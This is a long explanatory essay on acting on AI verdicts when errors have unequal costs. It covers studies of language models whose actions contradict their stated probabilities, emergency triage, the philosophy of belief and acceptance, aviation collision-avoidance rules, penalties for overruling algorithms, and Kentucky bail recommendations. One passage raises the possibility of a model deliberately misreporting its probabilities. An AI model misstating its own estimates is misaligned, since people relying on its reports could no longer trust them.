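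The researchers used five pairs of costs, with cost ratios from 0.1 to 10, which give action thresholds from 91% down to 9%. They presented each pair in eight ways, including as a decision to intervene, an insurance purchase, a bet and a trade. Two repetitions of each combination produced 16,000 prompts. They tested three sizes of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, all small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware.

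When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. For instance, a model might put a student's chance of dropping out at 30% but not intervene, even though the threshold for intervening was 9%. Larger models were barely more consistent than smaller ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others' actions still contradicted their probabilities on 15% to 50% of items.

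The models' probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points when the models answered directly, after the researchers allowed for random variation between answers. With step-by-step reasoning or a worked example, the shift was 10 to 27 points. These figures average the size of the changes, whether up or down, so they don't show that models exaggerate a risk when missing it would be costly. Some of the shift may come from asking the models to choose, whatever the costs, because the first question didn't mention a decision.

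A shift from 2% to 18% would move a patient from well below the radiologist's threshold to well above it, with no new evidence about the scan.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that the threshold rule implied. Training on short answers reduced contradictions in every model and cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. The improvement in decisions carried over to subjects absent from the training, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the training left out a whole class of presentations, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43% of actions still contradicted the stated probability.

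Training on step-by-step reasoning worked better for decisions. After this training, three of the larger models misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of items with familiar presentations. But on unfamiliar classes, three models did worse than they had with step-by-step reasoning before training, so they may have partly learned the examples rather than the rule.

The researchers also withheld one or both costs from half of the items. When models answered directly before training, they correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, on only 11% to 43% of items. After training on short answers, they did so on 85% to 99.7%. The best arrangement used two models, one to check that both costs were present and another to decide the complete cases. For five of the six models, it handled 88% to 99% of items correctly.

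None of this training made the probabilities more accurate. The researchers taught each model to stick to its first estimate and act on it, so a model whose first estimate was wrong would act on the bad estimate more consistently.

### Larger language models

Larger models seem to give more consistent probabilities, though the evidence comes from different tasks. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four diagnosis tasks to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The table shows how much two answers to the same probability question typically differed, in percentage points.

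| Model | Same question repeated | Costs added to the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 10 | 22 |

Mentioning the costs to GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its probabilities hardly more than asking twice did. The other two models moved a good deal. (The study of small models measured the shift differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

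A steady probability is of little use if it doesn't match what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model's stated probability reflects everything it has inferred about a patient, then someone who knows that probability shouldn't predict the disease any better after learning whether the model diagnosed it. But learning the model's decision reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The test can't rule out deliberate misreporting, but the stronger models' stated probabilities were a fairly good summary of what they had inferred.

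*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, reports that models could often describe their uncertainty accurately, yet acted as though errors had almost no consequences, even when the penalties were severe.

The most recent evidence on larger models comes from emergency triage, the decision about who needs hospital care at once. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. In that study, the service recognised only 48% of emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other cases to hospital.

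That could mean the service was bad at medicine, or that it had a high cut-off. To find out, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. They did the same with GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All four ranked patients well, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

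So the cut-off probably explains much of the failure, but not all of it, because even with the same number of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. The researchers couldn't test the service itself, because that version was no longer available. The 64 emergencies in this analysis were variations on a few written cases, and if each case appeared in all 16 of the study's variations, there were only four cases.

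When nobody stated the costs, the models behaved as though they had different cost ratios, and these ratios also changed with the amount of reasoning. A hospital that updated its language model could therefore change its balance between misses and false alarms without anyone deciding to.

Telling a model how much worse one error is than the other usually helps, but models don't follow the stated ratio exactly. In the triage study, the GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on stayed close to the requested ratio over most of its range. Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when told that one error was 100 times as bad as the other. Inferring a model's ratio from its decisions works better than asking the model what ratio it uses. In the diagnosis tasks, the ratios that GPT-5 with high reasoning reported accounted for 58% of its decisions, while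 ratios inferred from its behaviour accounted for 75%.

A doctor can keep the two judgements apart by asking a language model only for a probability, in a conversation that doesn't mention the costs, and then applying her own threshold. She would still need to know whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, and in the triage study most models' were not. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could have its doctors review a sample of local cases, then choose the cut-off for the model's stated probability that gives the lowest total cost at the hospital's own cost ratio. If the model overstates every risk in a consistent way, the cut-off will be higher. The hospital would have to repeat the review and reset the cut-off whenever its model or its patients changed.

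## Can one act on a verdict without believing it?

When the AI flags the scan that looks clear to the radiologist, she should keep the patient in hospital while believing that he isn't bleeding. This sounds odd, because people usually act on what they believe. Muñoz (2017) describes a familiar but disputed requirement to believe whatever one takes for granted in deciding what to do. If the requirement is right, the radiologist can't reason from the AI's verdict until she believes it.

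The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise.

### How acceptance differs from belief

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of reasoning from it. People can choose a policy but not a feeling, so they can decide to accept a claim but can't simply decide to believe it. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, discuss the example of offering someone a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The money might persuade her to take a drug that would make her believe it, but she couldn't believe it just because she wanted the money. But she could easily use 5 as the answer in a calculation if someone paid her to.

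People can also accept a claim for one purpose only. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is also relevant. For instance, a ward manager planning tonight's staffing might assume every bed will be full, because having too few nurses is worse than having one too many. If a colleague offered her a bet on it, she would drop the assumption and think about how many patients usually come in. Her belief about tonight's beds should be the same in both cases.

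Her reason for assuming the beds will fill is practical: having too few nurses would be dangerous. That danger is no evidence that the beds will fill, so it can't justify believing that they will. But she books nurses on that assumption, so she isn't pretending or imagining a full ward for the sake of argument.

Bratman connects acceptance with planning, which people need to do because their time is limited and they have to coordinate with others. Everyone reasons from premises they are not certain of. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3. Another train costs $2 but has an even chance of missing his stop, in which case he would pay a $5 fine. The cheaper train would cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. He can't rule out that the fare has gone up or that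 someone will mug him on the way, but he doesn't consider these possibilities because he wouldn't have time to consider every one like them.

### The juror

Cohen (1991), *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?*, also applies the distinction to trials. Suppose a juror hears a witness mention a confession, and the judge tells the jury to disregard it because the police obtained it illegally. The juror can't stop believing that the accused is guilty just because of this instruction. But he can leave the confession out of his premises, find the remaining evidence too weak, and vote to acquit. He then accepts that the accused is not guilty without believing it.

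The threshold rule does not explain his vote to acquit, because he may be certain that the accused is guilty. He has to acquit because a rule forbids him to use part of what he knows. Bratman points out that the premises a person reasonably accepts can leave out some of her beliefs and include claims she doesn't believe.

Criminal convictions, however, may require belief. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, the philosopher Lewis Ross favours convicting only on evidence that makes it rational to believe in guilt, and he observes that statistical evidence often fails to produce full belief. An AI's flag resembles statistical evidence, since its force comes from how often such flags have been right. One could therefore require belief before punishing anyone and still let a hospital keep a patient overnight because of a flag, since the stay is a precaution and doesn't condemn the patient.

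### Acting on a risk and adopting a premise

The radiologist could act on the flag without believing it by responding to the risk that it is right. She believes there is a 15.5% chance of a bleed, which is enough reason to keep the patient because her action threshold is 4.8%. She never takes it for granted that he is bleeding. She takes for granted only the size of the risk, which she believes, so she meets even the requirement that Muñoz describes.

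Alternatively, she could adopt "he is bleeding" as a working premise and plan his care as though it were true. Cohen and Bratman call this acceptance. It conflicts with the requirement because she doesn't believe the premise.

Either way she keeps the patient, but her later decisions might depend on whether she believes he is bleeding. Suppose a drug would reverse the effect of his blood thinner. Giving it to a patient who isn't bleeding could cause a clot, so withholding it from one who is bleeding is only 3 times as bad as giving it needlessly. The threshold for giving the drug is then a 25% chance of bleeding. At 15.5%, giving it has an expected cost of 0.845 and withholding it has one of 0.465, so she should withhold it. If she reasoned from "he is bleeding", she would give it.

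Acting on the risk is therefore better when a person has time to think and a trustworthy estimate of the chances. A premise is cruder but quicker to use and easier to share. A nurse told to treat a patient as a bleeding case until morning knows how often to check on him without needing to know the probability that he is bleeding.

A rule to comply goes further, because it settles in advance what people will do, whatever they think about the case. Such a rule makes most sense when people have no time to deliberate, when their own estimates are poor, or when other people's safety depends on their being predictable. All three conditions hold when two aircraft are about to collide.

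### The collision-avoidance rule

Airliners carry a system, called ACAS or TCAS, that tracks other aircraft by their radio signals. If it predicts a collision, it tells the crew to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. It is an older kind of automation than the radiologist's AI, but pilots can disagree with it in much the same way.

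On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, a controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone at two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system signalled the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

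The Boeing's crew obeyed the system. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend and kept descending, although the copilot questioned this twice. The controller didn't know what the system had told either crew. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

The rules at the time left room for the Tupolev crew's decision. BFU found that international procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision. Yet in 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had already circulated training guidance that pilots should follow the system if a controller contradicted it.

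ICAO made the rule firm after Überlingen, but an earlier accident prompted the change. In January 2001, two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a crew manoeuvred against the system's instruction. The Japanese report came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. That August, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) urged governments to ensure that pilots followed the system even against a controller's instructions. BFU asked for a firm rule in October 2002. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) records that the organisation strengthened its procedures with effect from 2003. In 2004, BFU asked ICAO to make the wording uniform and unambiguous.

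The British version, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, says pilots must follow the system's instruction immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, and must not manoeuvre the opposite way. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, ICAO gives priority to warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground. Once a pilot reports that she is following the system, the controller must not try to change her flight path until she reports that the conflict is over.

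The rule doesn't require pilots to believe that the system has picked the better direction. ICAO's reasons are that the controller may not know what the system has told the pilots, and that the other crew may be following the opposite instruction. Even if a pilot is right that her aircraft should have been the one to descend, climbing is safer for her once the other crew starts descending.

ICAO's training guidance explains that when a crew ignores an instruction from its collision-avoidance system, it limits the choices open to the other aircraft's system. The other aircraft is then less protected than if the crew's aircraft had carried no system at all. BFU concluded that the only permissible response to an instruction is to comply without delay.

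This argument is much weaker for radiology. When one crew obeys the system, obeying becomes safer for the other crew, but an AI's flag has no effect on whether the patient has a bleed. A radiologist also has more time than a pilot. The BFU argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than the system does. A radiologist might, because they may have last year's scan or know something about the patient.

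A hospital could still have a good reason to adopt a rule of compliance if its radiologists were overconfident. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a bleed at 0.2% and the AI flags the scan. Her credence rises to 1.8%, which is below her threshold, so she would send the patient home. The rule would keep him overnight, which by her estimate has an expected cost of 0.98, compared with 0.35 for sending him home. But if the true starting figure is 0.6%, as it was in Stockholm, the real chance after a flag is 5.2% and keeping him is the right decision. As with Raz's arbitrator, the rule works only if she can't reopen the question.

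### Is it insincere?

The radiologist can treat the patient as though he had a bleed, without believing that he has one, and not be insincere. Keeping him in hospital doesn't assert that he is bleeding. Similarly, people who insure houses that they believe won't burn down aren't being dishonest.

The critic could reply that her actions show what she really believes, and that if she thought the scan was clear, she would send the patient home. That would follow only if the two errors were equally bad. If someone offered her an even bet on whether he had a bleed, she would bet that he didn't, because she thinks that is more likely. She keeps him because she fears missing a bleed.

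The radiologist would be insincere if she wrote "bleed" in her report because the AI had flagged one. She can instead write that she sees no bleed, that the AI flagged one and where, and that she recommends observation because of the flag. *Deferring* similarly suggests that employees tell their boss when they are following an instruction although another option looks better to them. The boss may then explain the instruction or reconsider it. An AI that gives only a verdict won't do either, but colleagues who read the radiologist's report can.

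### Premises that turn into beliefs

The radiologist may also come to believe her working premise. *Deferring* attributes this danger partly to people being bad at keeping track of why they hold their views. The essay gives no data on how often this happens, but the danger is plausible.

In a hospital, a premise can also turn into a belief as it passes from one person to another. Suppose 4% of the hospital's head scans show a bleed, and a surgeon learns that the AI has flagged this one. He should put the chance of a bleed at 27%. If the radiologist has also written "bleed", and he thinks she has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, he will raise it to 88%. But she saw no bleed and was only repeating the AI's verdict, so he has counted that verdict twice. The chance is actually 15.5%.

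She can reduce this danger by recording her own reading before she sees the AI's verdict and keeping the two separate in her report. She can also say when the premise should lapse, for instance when the patient has a repeat scan in the morning. Similarly, under the aviation rule, a pilot follows the system only until the conflict is over and must then promptly return to the controller's instructions.

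If she acts on the risk instead, she never has to write or think that the patient is bleeding, so she has no premise that could turn into a belief. This is another reason to prefer acting on the risk when there is time.

### What to tell the patient

The patient will want to know why he can't go home, and the radiologist can't tell him why the AI flagged his scan. She or his treating doctor can explain the decision, though, because it depends on how often such flags are right and how bad a miss would be. She could tell him:

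"I don't see any bleeding on your scan, but our software has flagged a possible bleed. When it flags something I don't see, it is usually wrong, but it is right about 15 times in 100, and missing a bleed could do you serious harm. I'd like to keep you here tonight and stop your blood thinner."

All of that is true, and it tells him more than a report that simply agreed with the AI. She must not tell him that the scan shows a bleed or that she has found one. She also should not call the stay routine to avoid mentioning the software. If she is keeping him only because the hospital keeps everyone the AI flags, she should tell him about that rule and say that she would otherwise have sent him home.

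The explanation depends on someone having checked the AI's record. If the hospital doesn't know how often the AI is right when radiologists see nothing, she can't give a figure. She can still say that she disagrees with the software and is being cautious, but she should admit that she doesn't know how likely the software is to be right.

Telling him the truth also lets him disagree about the costs. If she told him he had a bleed, he would weigh the wrong risk.

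Professionals outside medicine face the same question of candour. A junior lawyer, for example, may doubt a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question and still follow it, but she shouldn't present it to a client as her own opinion.

### Do the stakes change what one knows?

So far, the costs of error have affected what the radiologist should do but not what she should believe. Some philosophers hold that they can affect both, because whether a person knows something, or is justified in believing it, can depend on her practical situation as well as her evidence. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic encroachment*, extend it to whether a claim is well enough supported to be a reason for believing other things.

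Ross and Schroeder give a pair of cases that make the view attractive. Hannah tells Sarah that she has put three sandwiches in the fridge, with peanut butter on the left, tuna in the middle and almond butter on the right. A friend with no allergies asks for almond butter. Sarah seems to know which sandwich it is, and hands it over.

In the other case, the visitor is her nephew, who slightly prefers almond butter to tuna but would die if he ate the peanut butter. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but can't tell the almond butter from the peanut butter, so she gives him the tuna. It now seems wrong to say that she knows the sandwich on the right is almond butter. Yet her evidence, Hannah's word, is the same in both cases.

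The argument from this case is that if Sarah knew the sandwich on the right was almond butter, she could rely on that in deciding what to do, and so could reasonably give her nephew that sandwich. She can't reasonably give it to him, so she doesn't know that it is almond butter.

Defenders of encroachment make a similar claim about justified belief. Quanbeck and Worsnip retell a pair of cases from a 2002 paper by Fantl and McGrath, in which someone at a station in Boston hears from a stranger that a train stops at Foxboro. Many people think she is justified in believing him if she is visiting friends and it hardly matters where the train stops, but that she isn't if her career depends on getting to Foxboro quickly. On the usual version of encroachment, she needs stronger evidence in the second case because relying on a false belief would harm her more.

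This threatens the claim that the radiologist can act on a flag she disbelieves. Since she can't reasonably treat the patient as though his scan were clear, she doesn't know that it is clear. At 84.5%, few people would say she knew it anyway. But if the same holds for justified belief, she shouldn't believe that it is clear either, and in general she shouldn't disbelieve any flag that the costs require her to act on.

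### Stakes and decisions

Defenders of encroachment don't all mean the same thing by it. Fantl and McGrath distinguish their view from the idea that knowledge depends on the stakes, which they associate with Jason Stanley's 2005 book. They hold that if someone knows a claim is true, any doubt she still has is too small to affect what she should do.

For the heart-valve patient, a false alarm is the worse error. His stakes are as high as the first patient's, but the radiologist should send him home whether or not she doubts "no bleed" because of the 15.5% chance of one. Her doubt therefore passes Fantl and McGrath's test in his case, but fails it in the first patient's case, where it is the reason for keeping the patient. Passing the test isn't enough for knowledge, but the two cases show that high stakes alone don't make a doubt fail it.

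"Stakes" is ambiguous as well. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes the stakes of events, of knowledge and of actions. A patient with an untreatable bleed has a great deal at stake in whether he is bleeding, but his doctors might have nothing at stake in any decision.

### Credence stays fixed while the threshold moves

1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) describes the simple reply that learning your guest has a peanut allergy gives you no evidence about the food, so it changes only how you should act. This matches the threshold rule exactly. The reply doesn't explain why it sounds wrong to say that Sarah knows which sandwich is safe, but a defender could answer that we hesitate because "she knows" suggests that her nephew may eat it.

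McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a subtler reply. On this reply, anything one knows is well enough supported to be a reason for action, but high stakes can defeat that reason without destroying the knowledge. Sarah would then know which sandwich is almond butter, but couldn't use that as a reason to give it to her nephew.

Many philosophers who accept encroachment agree that a person's credence, or degree of confidence, should depend only on the evidence and not on the stakes, a view Ross and Schroeder describe as widely held. These philosophers must then explain how costs can affect whether someone is justified in believing a claim without affecting how confident she should be. Ross and Schroeder credit one solution to Brian Weatherson and Dorit Ganson and, on a natural reading, to Fantl and McGrath. It keeps the simple view that believing a claim is having a high enough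 credence in it, and adds that the threshold depends on the practical situation.

For the radiologist, this means roughly that while she is deciding whether to send the patient home, she counts as believing he has no bleed only if she is more than 95% confident of it. She is 84.5% confident, so she doesn't believe it. If a student asked her about the same scan and nothing depended on the answer, 84.5% might be enough. So she could stop believing the scan was clear as she walked from the teaching room to the ward, without becoming any less confident.

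Ross and Schroeder reject this account. They think that to believe a claim is to be disposed, by default, to treat it as true when reasoning. People need such defaults because, like Renzo, they can't consider every possibility. But they have to override these defaults when the harm from a mistake is obvious, or they would take terrible risks. On their view, the radiologist can keep her belief that the scan is clear and decline to rely on it tonight, because she still has the disposition even if she overrides it on one occasion.

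On the moving-threshold account, therefore, no one can disbelieve a verdict that she ought to act on, at least while she is making the decision, whereas Ross and Schroeder's account allows this, although her belief may not be justified. Schroeder argues separately that the consequences of relying on a false belief can be epistemic reasons against holding it, even though they are not evidence that it is false.

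*Pragmatic Encroachment and the Threshold Problem* (2023) discusses a problem that arises when one question bears on several decisions at once, and Ross and Schroeder's account handles it better than the moving-threshold account does. Whether the patient has a bleed affects whether to keep him in hospital, whether to give him the reversing drug and what to tell the student. These decisions have different thresholds, and the radiologist may face all of them in the same minute. On the moving-threshold account, it is hard to say whether she then believes the scan is clear. On Ross and Schroeder's, she can have one belief and rely on it for some decisions but not others.

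Quanbeck and Worsnip raise a different difficulty for encroachment. Defenders of encroachment usually think that the risk of missing an important train should affect what one may believe, but that a bribe or a threat should not. Worsnip has argued that none of the defenders' most promising principles separates these cases.

Quanbeck and Worsnip suggest instead that the evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude, such as believing a claim or suspending judgement about it. Practical considerations can then settle which of the permitted attitudes a person should have. At 84.5%, the radiologist's evidence might permit either believing that the scan is clear or suspending judgement, and the danger of a miss might favour suspending.

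### If the challenge succeeds

If the defenders of encroachment are right, she must not disbelieve a flag that she ought to act on, so she should say "the scan is probably clear" instead of "I believe the scan is clear". She should still keep the patient, because the calculation uses only her credence. She could tell him the same things as before, since they are all only statements of probability.

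In *Belief and Credence*, Jackson argues that the debate over encroachment depends on whether belief or credence is in question. If costs affect only belief, we can still distinguish how likely a bleed is from what to do about it. A professional can still act on a verdict that she thinks is probably wrong, even if philosophers disagree about whether to call her attitude disbelief.

The distinction would be in serious doubt only if the costs of errors could also change the credence a person ought to have. Most participants in the debate reject this, but Ross and Schroeder name Stanley as a dissenter. If the danger of missing a bleed justified raising the radiologist's credence from 15.5% to 30%, and she then applied the 4.8% threshold, she would count the cost of a miss twice. She could avoid this by using the AI's record instead of her credence in the calculation, since the share of such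 flags that are right doesn't depend on how bad a miss would be.

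## Why do professionals follow or overrule an AI against their own judgement?

A radiologist can override an AI's recommendation without thinking the AI is wrong. She might suspect a bleed on a scan but, after the AI clears it, agree that the patient probably isn't bleeding. She should still keep him in hospital, because missing a bleed would be much worse than a false alarm. In the hospital's records, her decision would look the same as that of a colleague who thought the AI had missed a bleed.

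If she sent home the patient with the flagged scan, her decision would be equally hard to interpret. She might have given the flag so little weight that she still put the chance of a bleed below 4.8%. She might have reached the correct 15.5% but thought a miss only three times as bad as a false alarm, which would put her threshold at 25%. Or she might have been worried about something that affects only her, such as a manager who complains about full beds. The decision shows only that the odds of a bleed, as she saw them, multiplied by her cost ratio came to less than 1, so neither number can be worked out from the decision alone.

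Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for both a probability and a decision, but records from hospitals and courts usually contain only the decision. Economists have therefore modelled how personal costs would affect decisions, and looked for situations where those costs changed but the information did not.

### A penalty for being wrong against the AI

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a professional faces a personal penalty only if she goes against the AI's recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Apart from that, she draws the right conclusion from the recommendation and agrees with her employer about how bad each error is.

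This penalty gives her two action thresholds, one for each verdict. Suppose the AI has cleared a scan, and *p* is the radiologist's credence in a bleed after she has taken the clearance into account. If she keeps the patient and he has no bleed, she bears the penalty as well as the cost of the false alarm. If she sends him home, she is following the AI, so a miss costs only the usual amount:

- expected cost of keeping him = (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm + penalty)
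- expected cost of sending him home = *p* × cost of a miss

The two are equal when *p* reaches:

threshold after a clearance = (cost of a false alarm + penalty) / (cost of a false alarm + penalty + cost of a miss)

After a flag, she risks the penalty only by sending the patient home, so it adds to the cost of a miss instead:

threshold after a flag = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss + penalty)

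A penalty therefore raises the threshold after a clearance and lowers it after a flag. Both changes make her more likely to follow the AI.

Suppose the hospital reviews every unnecessary stay that the AI had advised against, and the radiologist dreads these reviews enough to raise her cost of a false alarm from 1 to 5. After the AI clears a patient, her threshold for keeping him rises from 1/21, or 4.8%, to 5/25, or 20%. Her credence in a bleed is 14.3%, so she sends him home. Her expected cost is 0.857 × 5 = 4.3 if she keeps him and 0.143 × 20 = 2.9 if she sends him home.

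The expected harm to the patient from staying in hospital is still about 0.9, so her decision leaves him worse off by about 2, the equivalent of two unnecessary nights there. Any penalty above about 2.3 would have led her to the same decision. The reviews have not changed how likely she thinks a bleed is, though an observer might conclude that the AI had persuaded her.

If she faces a penalty for each kind of error, she could treat two patients with the same risk differently. Suppose her threshold after a flag has also fallen to 2.4%, because she fears an investigation if she misses a flagged bleed. If two patients each have a 10% chance of a bleed once she has considered everything, she keeps the one whose scan the AI flagged and sends home the one whose scan it cleared.

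McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people are penalized for overruling a recommendation and being wrong, larger penalties make them follow recommendations more often and never improve the outcomes their employer cares about. In some settings, even people who combine information correctly do worse with recommendations than without them, because they can ignore unhelpful advice but not the penalty for contradicting it. The penalty influences people most when they are unsure which action is right, and has no effect when they are certain, because they then run no risk of being wrong.

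These results assume that the professional and her employer agree on how bad each error is. If they don't, a penalty can help. Suppose a radiologist thinks a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, while her hospital thinks it is 20 times as bad. A penalty equivalent to 18 false alarms for missing a flagged bleed would lower her threshold after a flag from 33% to the hospital's 4.8%. It would not change her threshold for scans the AI had cleared.

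### Where the penalty might come from

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people who investigate a bad outcome will look harder at a decision that went against a recommendation. A manager who hires someone against an algorithm's advice has more to explain if the new employee performs badly. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice. Researchers have used mock jurors to study how an AI's verdict affects the blame.

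The penalty is probably larger for a miss than for a false alarm. A judge who goes against advice may face an outcry if he releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but he faces little scrutiny if he jails a harmless one, because nobody sees how that defendant would have behaved outside. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may face an objection from an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. The penalty of 4 for a false alarm therefore suits a hospital that is short of beds and checks how it uses them. Elsewhere, fear of blame may mostly lead radiologists to follow flags.

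A penalty could also arise without any investigation. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the radiologist's reference point is the AI's recommendation, an unnecessary stay after the AI cleared the patient feels like a loss, because following the AI would have avoided it.

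McLaughlin and Spiess show that this has the same effect as a penalty proportional to the cost of the error. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains acts as though errors made by overruling the AI cost twice as much. The radiologist's threshold would then be 9.1% after a clearance and 2.4% after a flag, so at 14.3% she would still keep the patient. She would send him home only if she felt losses more than 3.3 times as strongly as gains.

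Some burdens, such as the time it takes to write a justification, fall on everyone who contradicts an AI, right or wrong. Even a small burden of this kind can strongly affect decisions. If overruling a flag were slightly worse for the radiologist than an unnecessary stay is for the patient, she would follow every flag, including one she knew was false. This result is extreme, and McLaughlin and Spiess think this version of the model may be less realistic. But it suggests that a hospital shouldn't make overriding an AI much more work than agreeing with it.

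### Withholding some recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess's main remedy is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. It might report "don't know" for middling scores, as one sepsis algorithm is trained to do. The professional then has no recommendation to contradict, so she can use her own information without fear of the penalty.

For example, suppose the radiologist has 1,000 patients who each have a 60% chance of a bleed before the AI gives its verdict. At the middle cut-off, where the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it clears 420 of them, including 60 who are bleeding. Without a penalty, she would keep all 1,000, at a total cost to patients of 400. With the penalty of 4, she would send the 420 home, and the total cost to patients would rise to 1,240.

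Suppose the AI clears only patients who score below the low cut-off, and gives no verdict on those between the low and middle cut-offs. It clears 246 patients, and she is right to send them home even though 6 are bleeding. For the 174 who get no verdict, her threshold returns to 4.8%, and she keeps them because 31% are bleeding. The total cost falls to 280.

Part of that saving comes from better information, because she can infer from the lack of a verdict that the score was in the middle. The change would have saved 120 even without the penalty, compared with 960 with it.

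A hospital could instead lower the cut-off, so that the AI cleared fewer patients and flagged the rest. Under some further assumptions, McLaughlin and Spiess find that an algorithm should give recommendations less often if people are afraid to contradict it. For this group, a lower cut-off would work as well as withholding verdicts. But of 1,000 patients whose scans look clear to the doctor, the AI would then flag about 412, and a penalty for missing a flagged bleed would make her keep all of them. If the AI withheld its uncertain verdicts, she could send 296 of the 412 home.

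The same idea can apply to an AI that reports a probability, because a doctor may treat a high probability as a recommendation to act. McLaughlin and Spiess show that hiding some of the probabilities can help someone who faces a penalty. Without the penalty it would never help, because it removes information.

The remedy works only if nobody blames the professional for errors in cases without a recommendation. If the hospital kept the hidden scores and showed them to investigators after a miss, the penalty would return. The professional also has to know what a missing verdict means, because she would lose the information it carries if she thought the software had failed to run.

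### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory, and Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) provides evidence for it. Albright studied about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, court staff used the same checklist to score each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again. They described the case to a judge by phone, often saying whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

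In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation that judges set lenient bail, meaning release without having to post money, for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of defendants scored below 14 out of 24, which counted as low or moderate risk, but only 32% had received lenient bail before the law. Albright calculates that recommending lenient bail only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges could therefore accept the scores but disagree with the cut-off.

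After the law, the rate of lenient bail rose about 15 percentage points more for defendants at low or moderate risk than for those at high risk. That was an increase of about half on a starting rate of 31%. The change among high-risk defendants is probably what would have happened to the others without the recommendations, since most other changes in the courts should have affected both groups. The law also directed police to stop making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

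She also compared cases just below the cut-off of 14 with cases just above it. Their risks were almost the same, but after June 2011 only those below it came with a recommendation. Cases just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of that gap had other causes, since cases below the cut-off were labelled "moderate" and those above it "high", and defendants just above it more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so the recommendation seems to account for the other 6.2.

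### The confound

The law also required judges to consider the risk labels, which they had previously been free to ignore. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges considering a label in cases they would previously have decided without one.

Albright estimated the effect of the labels using the scale's other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. Cases on either side received the same recommendation, so any gap there should come from the labels alone. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely lenient bail was just below each cut-off than just above it.

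| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate: same recommendation on both sides | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high: recommendation only below the cut-off | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

At the lower cut-off, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it. Albright infers that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. The law therefore introduced the labels in only about a fifth of cases, so the 6.2 points can include no more than a fifth of the labels' effect.

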